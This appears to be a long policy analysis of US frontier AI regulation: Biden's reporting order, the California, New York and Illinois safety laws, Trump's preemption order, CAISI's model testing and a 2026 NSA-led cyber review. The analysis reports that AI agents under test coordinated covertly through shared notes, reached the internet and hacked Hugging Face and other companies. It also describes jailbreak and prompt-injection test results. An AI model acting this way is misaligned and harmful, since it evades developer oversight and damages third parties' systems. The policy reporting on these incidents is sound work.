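Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that the Defense Production Act, the law behind the order, expires unless Congress keeps extending it, and that the most recent extension ran only through September 2026. Even a future president who kept Biden's reporting rule would have needed Congress to renew the law.

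The executive order worked fairly well while it was in force. Agencies met many of their deadlines, and developers sent the Commerce Department information that they might otherwise have kept to themselves. Waiting for Congress would have meant having no reporting rule in 2024, when lawmakers had 78 active AI bills before them, according to a tally that Chilson cited. The rule did not last because it had no statute behind it. A statute might also have given the government the power to stop a dangerous release, which the order never did.

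### Did Biden stretch a defense law too far?

Chilson made the fullest case that Biden used the Defense Production Act for something it wasn't meant to do. Congress passed the act so that the government could obtain the goods it needs for national defense. Officials typically use it to put government orders ahead of other customers' or to pay for more factory capacity. Biden wanted confidential information about commercial products rather than more AI, and the companies he wanted it from might have no government contracts.

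The order did not identify which part of the act allowed this. Chilson thought it was most likely section 705, which the government mostly uses to survey whether American industry can supply what the military needs. The United States had no AI shortage for such a survey to investigate. He also argued that the act is for emergencies, whereas Biden imposed "ongoing" duties with no end date.

Several Republicans agreed. At a U.S. House subcommittee hearing in March 2024, the chair, Nancy Mace, called the use of the act "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal". The attorneys general of 20 states had made a similar argument in a letter to the Commerce Secretary.

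The Biden administration replied that the threat AI posed to national security justified using the act, according to Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Politico that there was no national emergency on AI. His objection looks weaker now, because in June 2026 the Trump administration itself treated a model's hacking abilities as urgent enough to restrict access to it.

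Biden's stronger defense is that he used one of the act's milder powers. Rozenshtein explains that the reporting rule relied on the act's authority to gather information, not to make companies accept contracts or hand over goods. Commerce already had regulations for industrial surveys, and its 2024 proposal would have added AI reports to them. That is a reasonable basis for asking who owns large computing clusters and how well they guard model weights, but a less convincing one for collecting safety test results every quarter, indefinitely, from companies that sell mainly to the public.

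No court appears to have settled the question before Trump revoked the order, and the legal objection concerned only a small part of it. Chilson accepted that a president may tell agencies to gather information and manage their own use of AI, and he thought some of those instructions were advisable. Trump revoked these lawful parts along with the disputed one, so the order's legal weakness cannot be the whole reason it ended.

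Chilson also warned that Biden was setting "a legal precedent for unilateral Presidential regulation of the economy", and later events have supported that concern. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Hegseth was probably threatening to use the act's power to compel companies to supply goods and services, which is far more coercive than a reporting rule. Rozenshtein thinks Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the act does not cover AI at all, though the company could still argue that the act does not allow this demand.

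## The attempt to replace state AI laws with one national policy

After Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, no federal rule required frontier developers to report their safety tests. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models. The Trump administration wants to replace the states' AI laws with a single, lighter national policy. Congress has not passed one, and a president alone cannot override state law.

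### What California, New York and Illinois require

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to build in a way to shut down their models and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying that rules should be based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities are developing. He then convened a group of experts, and legislators based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an early draft, called the approach "light-touch" because developers would have to explain how they manage catastrophic risks but not meet any particular standard.

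Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

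Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a short report when releasing it, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework that explains how they test for catastrophic abilities, what they do when they find them, how they protect model weights, and how they manage the risks of models that only their own staff use. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from this internal use.

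A large developer must also comply with its own framework, which gives legal force to promises much like those of 2023. Suppose a company's framework rules out releasing a model that can help a novice make a pathogen until certain safeguards are in place. If the company releases it anyway, California can fine it up to $1 million. But the company could loosen its framework first, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine is also small, at about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold.

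New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal "nearly verbatim" to SB 53, and that legislators then won back some of what she had cut. She signed the act in December 2025 and the final amendments in March 2026. Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois is the first state to require AI developers to hire independent auditors.

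| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue that triggers the fullest duties | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
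| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Mostly takes effect January 1, 2027 |

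The duty to report incidents is narrow. The theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a case from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents with the usual safeguards turned off. The agents found a way to communicate with one another, got onto the internet and worked together to hack into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. If an event like this injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage, the developer has to report it only if the model used deception to get around the developer's controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition of a reportable incident.

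New York is still building the office that will receive these reports. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the office's first full-time hire in September. The office has since opened registration for large developers, who must register by January 1, and the state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

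### From a moratorium to an executive order

Republicans in Congress first tried to stop state AI laws in 2025, before any of these three had passed, by putting a ten-year moratorium into a large budget bill. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that states could not have enforced laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but could have kept laws that made AI easier to use. The moratorium would have covered rules on hiring software and chatbots as well as frontier models. Supporters offered to shorten it to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it.

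Almost every Republican senator voted to remove the moratorium, so it had little support in that form. The vote was not a rejection of all preemption, and members of Congress have since proposed narrower versions, including a draft House bill that would block state laws on AI development for three years.

Trump then acted without Congress. On December 11, 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. He gave federal officials these instructions:

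- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to part of the remaining money in a federal broadband program.
- Other agencies had to consider denying discretionary grants to states with such laws unless the states agreed not to enforce them while they received the money.
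- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and other communications, had to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The FTC had 90 days to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
- Two White House advisers had to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws.

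The advisers could not propose overriding otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, or rules on a state government's own use of AI. Trump placed no such limits on the litigation task force.

### Why the order cannot override a state law

An executive order can override state law only if it uses a power that the Constitution or a statute gives the president, because the Supremacy Clause does not cover executive orders in themselves. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by executive order, because he had no constitutional or statutory power to do so.

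Trump's order does not void any state law. SB 53 took effect three weeks after he signed the order, and a developer that ignored SB 53 because of the order would still owe the fine. To remove a state law, the federal government has to convince a court that the law is invalid for some reason other than the order, and Trump suggested several.

He first suggested arguing that states unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Courts strike down state laws that favor local businesses over outsiders, or that burden trade between states far more than they benefit the public. SB 53 treats developers in Texas and San Francisco alike, but the government could argue that California is effectively regulating models for the whole country. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though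 farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat.

The order also mentions preemption by existing federal regulations. To preempt state laws this way, the government would need a regulation that conflicts with them, but no binding federal rule covers frontier developers' safety frameworks. The review scheme that Trump created in June 2026 is voluntary, so a company can take part and still obey SB 53.

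A First Amendment challenge is probably the most serious legal threat to the three laws. Trump asked the Commerce Department to identify laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated it by requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that what it must write about catastrophic risk is just as much a matter of opinion. California could reply that SB 53 concerns the hazards of a product, and that courts usually let governments require factual safety information. Even if the challenge succeeded, the duty to send confidential incident reports to the state might survive.

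The FTC theory does not fit SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, because they do not regulate what a model answers. Trump's example was a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said might force models to produce false results. An FTC policy statement would also only explain how the agency interprets its own statute, and a judge could disagree.

The FCC would have to show that Congress gave it power over AI models, which are not obviously a form of communication by wire or radio. The agency lost a similar argument in 2019, when a federal appeals court ruled that it could not block all state net neutrality laws after giving up its own authority to impose such rules.

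Funding conditions leave a state's law in force but make it expensive to keep. Congress created the broadband program in 2021 to connect people to the internet, and the Supreme Court requires conditions on federal grants to be clear and related to the grants' purpose. Trump's order told the Commerce Department to explain how fragmented AI laws threaten the growth of applications that depend on fast networks, but that rationale is only weakly related to a law about biological weapons. A state might still give in, because it could need the money before a court decided the case.

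### What the administration has challenged

By July 2026 the federal government had not challenged California's or New York's frontier law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The firm thought Illinois's law might be more open to challenge because of its audit provisions, but it found the White House's position hard to predict. In June Trump had told federal agencies to take a more active role in managing the risks of advanced AI. That would make it awkward for his lawyers to argue that states have no good reason to ask about the same risks.

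The administration has opposed other kinds of AI law. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described a July proposal that singled out Colorado's discrimination law, although Colorado had already repealed it. In August the Justice Department backed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its lawsuit against Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, which creates fake nude images of people. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that the department filed a statement of interest, which gives the court the government's view of a case and is a much smaller step than suing the state.

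States kept legislating on frontier AI despite the threat of lawsuits and lost grants. New York completed its law in March 2026, Illinois passed one in the summer, and Connecticut gave whistleblowers at frontier developers protections similar to California's.

### A patchwork or a copy?

Trump justified the order partly by warning of "50 different regulatory regimes". Lawyers who advise AI companies disagree about whether the frontier laws fit that description. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "essentially a national framework".

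The texts mostly support Crowell & Moring. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final version of the RAISE Act, copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word and lists the same ten subjects for a safety framework. Illinois's definition is also nearly identical. None of the three laws appears to forbid anything that another requires, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will also meet California's 15-day deadline.

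This was partly deliberate. According to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, Hochul said that New York was building on California's law to create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reported that OpenAI has endorsed the shared model as the basis for a de facto national standard and calls the approach "reverse federalism".

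California and Illinois also accept the argument against a patchwork of rules within their own borders. California bars its cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves regulation of frontier models to the state.

The laws could still diverge. On May 15, 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, introduced two bills to extend it. *Senate Bill 10373* (New York State Senate, 2026) would add third-party verification, and *Senate Bill 10456* (New York State Senate, 2026) would require the state's AI office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks by July 2028. According to Spangler, Hochul has also said that New York could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". A developer could follow New York's stricter rules everywhere, but New York's officials would then be making decisions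 for people in other states. Two states' laws would truly conflict only if a company could not obey both, for instance if one state required it to publish test details that the other required it to keep secret.

### What the extra laws cost

The best way to judge the patchwork argument would be to measure what each additional state law costs a company, but Trump's order contains no such figure. A useful estimate would exclude the cost of writing and following a safety framework, because a developer would probably have to do both under a single national law too. Legislators in California and New York also found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily.

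A large developer that already complies with SB 53 has extra work to do in New York and Illinois. New York requires it to register, renew its registration every two years, pay a share of the AI office's costs and report incidents faster. Illinois requires it to register every year, pay another share, send incident reports to two more offices and publish its risk summaries in a machine-readable format. From 2028, it also has to pay for a yearly audit in Illinois. The audit is probably the only large expense, and it comes from Illinois's decision to require more, which a national law could also do.

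The order's claim that a patchwork of laws is especially hard on start-ups applies poorly to the frontier laws. Most start-ups will never train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and one that did would have only the lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

The argument is stronger for other AI laws. MultiState tracks thousands of AI-related state bills, but only a handful each session concern catastrophic risks. A small company that sells hiring software in 20 states could have to follow a different definition of discrimination and send applicants a different notice in each, and it may have no legal department. That would be a reason for national rules on hiring software, but it does not show that three similar laws on frontier models are a serious burden.

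### Can states work as laboratories?

The history of outside audits partly supports defenders of state laws, who hope that states will learn from one another's experiments. In July 2025 a California Assembly committee proposed yearly audits from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final version of SB 53 left them out, as did New York's law. Illinois then adopted them, starting in 2028. If auditors there find serious problems that the companies' own reports missed, other states and Congress will have a good reason to require audits too.

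Frontier developers are poor subjects for this kind of experiment, though. To find out whether audits make companies safer, researchers would want to compare audited developers with similar unaudited ones. But the same few companies offer their models across the country, so Illinois will probably require audits of nearly all of them. Catastrophes are also too rare to serve as a measure of safety. Researchers could compare the companies' conduct before and after 2028, but they would struggle to separate the effect of the audits from that of other changes in the industry.

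The more closely states copy one another's AI laws, the less anyone can learn from comparing them. Copying weakens both the argument that states serve as laboratories for policy and the complaint that their laws form a patchwork. Defenders of state laws can still argue that states are useful because they act first.

### What would remain if the state laws disappeared

The stronger argument for keeping the state laws is that Congress has put nothing in their place. If a court struck down SB 53, large developers in California could stop publishing safety frameworks without breaking any federal law. People harmed by a model could still sue for negligence, and the FTC could act against deception, but both usually begin after something has gone wrong. Trump has said he wants a national standard, yet he told the litigation task force to start work before one existed.

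Many state officials want federal rules too. A group of 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to establish a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately, according to a September announcement from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). Their request is compatible with a national policy that replaces state laws, as long as the national rules are in place before state laws are replaced.

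California and New York can already accept compliance with a federal standard on incident reporting in place of their own, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* goes further. It lets a developer satisfy the whole act by following a federal standard, provided that the standard also covers catastrophic risk in an equivalent way and requires independent audits. Congress could therefore relieve companies of much of the duplication, without overriding any state law, by passing a standard as strong as the states' own.

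The federal standard can be a guidance document instead of a law in all three states. In New York and Illinois, a company that chooses to follow such a document and then fails to do so has violated state law. For example, if NIST published suitable guidelines on reporting AI incidents, New York could fine a developer for breaking them, even though no federal agency could.

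## Federal testing of AI models before release

State laws on frontier AI rely mostly on what developers report about their own models. Federal scientists can also test the models directly. CAISI, the testing center in the Commerce Department, does this under voluntary agreements dating from 2024. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a separate review of models' hacking abilities and gave the main decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). Neither arrangement lets officials block a release.

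### CAISI's agreements with developers

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, keeping its testing work but narrowing its purpose. In the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also gave it jobs that have little to do with safety, such as tracking competition with foreign AI and opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

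CAISI needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the administration's priorities. Government scientists can examine a model before and after its release. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that no company or federal agency has to act on what they find.

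The public has learned little from these agreements. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2024 versions had no provisions for informing the public about the tests. The Commerce Department later took down its web page about the May agreements. ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* reported that the link then led to CAISI's site and that nobody had explained the change. Transformer's sources said in July that CAISI was still testing frontier models.

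CAISI can call on other agencies for tests that require secret or specialized knowledge. It leads a task force called TRAINS, which, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, includes experts from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health.

### How CAISI tested a DeepSeek model

CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro is an example of its published work. V4 Pro is an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download its weights, so CAISI did not need an agreement with the company to test it.

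CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek's V4 Pro with three American models on nine benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI chose the benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look weak. The tasks in two of the benchmarks are not public, so it is unlikely that any developer had trained a model on them.

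A simple average would treat easy and hard tasks alike. CAISI instead borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Here the students are AI models. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

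A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI found the abilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to each of the five fields. It then put the models' abilities on a scale where every extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task.

| | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
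| Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| Unpublished software tasks | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| Public science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| Overall ability score | 1260 | 999 | 800 | 749 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 460 points below GPT-5.5, which means that if V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own test results suggested a gap of about two months.

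The models scored much closer together on the public science questions than on the unpublished software tasks. This may be because developers tuned their models to well-known tests, although the two benchmarks also measure different skills. CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the challenges, which makes that comparison less certain.

These scores measure ability, but a model's danger also depends on whether it refuses harmful requests. CAISI tested this in its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique (a way of getting around a model's safeguards). The American models complied with 8 percent. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12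 times more likely to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.

Lutnick used that evaluation to announce that "American AI dominates", which might raise doubts about whether CAISI's scientists were free to report anything else. The 2026 evaluation is somewhat reassuring because it included a finding that did not help American companies. CAISI reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

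### Money, leadership and the halt in publishing

Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. IFP, a think tank, estimates that CAISI actually has about $15 million for the year because it also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. IFP estimates that each technical expert costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 experts, even if CAISI bought no computing power.

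IFP calculates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it, or $26 million for a basic version. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has suggested close to $100 million, according to FedScoop (2026). Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee had approved his bill to write CAISI into law, which would make the center harder for a president to abolish. Transformer reported that a budget rule limited the bill's funding to $20 million.

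Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. When OpenAI and Anthropic published safety documents for their leading models in mid-2026, they listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have reported flaws to the companies privately, but there is no public evidence that its tests made those models safer.

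CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026).

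ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI still had no permanent director. Critics of the center's closer ties to the White House worried that officials might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the ties could bring CAISI more influence and money. Both could happen, but a director the White House can remove within days will find it hard to publish results that embarrass the president or his allies.

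Officials have already restricted what CAISI publishes. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarized a Wall Street Journal report from June that Cairncross and others had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's new order. However, CAISI later published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on June 16. It found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. If officials permit reports only on Chinese models, the public will learn least about the most capable models.

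### What Trump ordered in June 2026

Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, 2026, but postponed the signing that day. According to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026), he said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. The administration had reportedly considered making reviews mandatory but dropped the idea. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, created a voluntary review.

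In the order, published in the Federal Register, Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the review. They had to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They also had to write a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their models.

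The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting Cairncross, Kratsios, CISA and, where appropriate, others in the Defense Department. The Commerce Department is not on that list, although the agencies had to consult Commerce's NIST when designing the benchmark and the framework. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to Gizmodo, that some officials believed Trump was giving a new group work that CAISI already did.

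Under the order's text, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These are organizations, such as power companies or banks, that get a model early to find and fix flaws in their own systems. News reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release, but the public gets the model after the partners do, and Trump set no minimum time between the two releases.

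The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies therefore cannot use the order to make the review compulsory, but they keep their powers under other laws. Wilson Sonsini (2026) noted that the clause does not mention export controls, which the administration used later in June to take two Anthropic models offline. The firm added that a model designated for its hacking ability would be a strong candidate for such controls.

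A developer that volunteers for the review might therefore supply the evidence for restricting its own model. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, warned that developers that decline might be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being selected as trusted partners. A company that depends on federal business may therefore not feel free to refuse, even though the review is legally voluntary.

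### One model's path through the review

A hypothetical developer, Northfield, has nearly finished Heron, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Because the benchmark is classified, Northfield has to ask the government whether Heron is a covered frontier model.

Government testers give Heron a set of hard hacking tasks. If the secret threshold is 60 percent and Heron solves 64 percent, the NSA's director designates it a covered frontier model. Northfield may never learn either number, because officials share assessments only "as appropriate". The order sets no deadline for an answer, and Wilson Sonsini's lawyers see little opportunity for a developer to contest the result.

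Northfield then gives the government access for 30 days. The government reportedly has to hold submitted models in high-security environments, log who uses them, and limit employees' access (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). These precautions matter because, as the Congressional Research Service warned, a government store of sensitive details about frontier models would attract hackers.

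During the 30 days, the testers discover that Heron can break into a program that many hospitals use to store patient records. They can report the flaw to the Treasury's clearinghouse, which helps the program's maker distribute a fix. They can also ask Northfield to make Heron refuse requests to break into the program. Under this order, they cannot require Northfield to do so or to delay the release.

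Next, Northfield and the government choose the trusted partners, perhaps including a hospital network, a bank and an electricity company. The partners use Heron to find and repair flaws in their own systems. Northfield can then release Heron to everyone.

In this case the review would help even though nobody could block the release, because some hospitals would fix the flaw before criminals could use Heron to find it. But the benefit depends on how quickly hospitals install the fix. If a small rural hospital takes three months to install it, Northfield could lawfully release Heron while that hospital is still exposed.

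### The unpublished framework

On August 3, 2026, a White House official said that the agencies had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went over the framework with companies at the White House. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the attendees included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies.

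Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to show the framework to anyone else. Trump had ordered a classified benchmark, but not a classified framework. A White House official told Axios that the framework being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the review as a "de facto" licensing system.

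Some details have leaked. Nolan reported that the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they are state-of-the-art and pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials from several agencies carry out the review, and they want models as close to launch as possible.

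The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. This could help their developers, who would face fewer delays than Google or OpenAI. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that open-source developers had mostly been left out of the preview. Some of these companies do not know whether they could submit their models, and fear that customers will prefer ones that look government-approved. A hospital choosing between two similar models, for example, might well pick the one that federal experts had examined, even if the other were just as safe.

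Leaving out open-weight models also creates a security problem. Developers cannot recall these models once people have downloaded them, so testing before release is more important for them than for closed models. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models and would probably not join a voluntary American review, so CAISI has to test those models after release. American developers of open-weight models might take part if the government let them.

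Most of what is known about the government's reviews predates the framework. OpenAI worked closely with officials before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, a cybersecurity model, the same month. In August, Rozen (2026) reported in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* that the White House had not explained what the tests would measure or how officials would report the results. In October, Conner wrote that it was still unclear which models the framework covers and whether participating developers can share models with foreign governments. Britain's institute depends on that kind of sharing to test models before release.

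### Which parts need to be secret?

Secrecy is easiest to justify for the test tasks, which may involve real flaws that nobody has fixed. Publishing the tasks would reveal those flaws to attackers. Developers could also train models on published tasks, which would make the scores meaningless. CAISI kept some of its tasks private for a similar reason, but it published its method, its scores and a general description of each benchmark. The NSA could probably publish more than it does without revealing the tasks.

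Whether to publish the threshold is a harder question. If the NSA published it, attackers would learn which hacking skills worry the government most, and a developer might keep a model just below the limit to avoid review. But while the threshold remains secret, developers cannot plan releases around it, and outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA treats all companies alike. The administration's disputes with Anthropic make unequal treatment a realistic concern.

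The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticized the order because the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centers do not depend on money from AI developers, and their staff already work with the NSA and other security agencies. Independent assessment would make errors less likely without exposing the benchmark, but it would take more time, and citizens would still have to trust a process they could not see.

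The government has much less reason to hide the rest of the framework. An attacker would gain little from knowing how the government protects a company's trade secrets or what qualifies an organization as a trusted partner. Officials might reasonably withhold the partners' names, since a thief could target the one with the weakest security. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing partners.

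People who disagree about regulation have criticized the secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who generally opposes heavy regulation, saw a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can question it.

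Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, made a more limited request in a June 26 letter, asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's role but argued that published tests help other researchers and warn businesses about unsafe Chinese models. Officials could follow his advice by waiting until companies have fixed the flaws that a model found, then publishing the model's scores and the changes its developer made.

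### What a 30-day hacking test can miss

The benchmark covers only hacking. If Heron were mediocre at hacking but could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the NSA's director would have no reason to designate it. CAISI might notice the danger if Northfield had signed an agreement, but Northfield could ignore the warning and the public might never hear of it.

Thirty days is also a short time to find out what a model can do. IFP explains that a model's performance depends on its tools and instructions, so evaluators have to try many combinations to find its best performance. They may also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to learn whether it failed because the task was too hard or because the test was faulty. After release, millions of users can keep experimenting for years. A low score in the review may only mean that the testers did not find the right approach in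 time.

The government prefers to test nearly finished models, so testers see something close to what the public will get, including its safeguards. But a developer that has announced a launch date will be reluctant to fix a deep problem, and retraining could take months. Testing an early version as well would give the developer more time, though the results would be a less reliable guide to the final model.

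A review before release can also come too late, because a developer's own staff may use a model for months before the public does, and the model can put other companies' systems at risk during that time. At a conference in August, OpenAI researchers traced their agents' July break-in at Hugging Face back to early May. According to an account that Nolan summarized, agents evaluating an unreleased model had started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes became a kind of message board where agents shared partial attacks and divided up the work. Anthropic also disclosed that some of its models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests, as Rozen reported.

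The reported limits on employees' access might help during the review, but they would also give companies a reason not to take part, since a developer could lose the use of its best model for a month while competitors kept using theirs. The limits also would not cover the months before the review begins.

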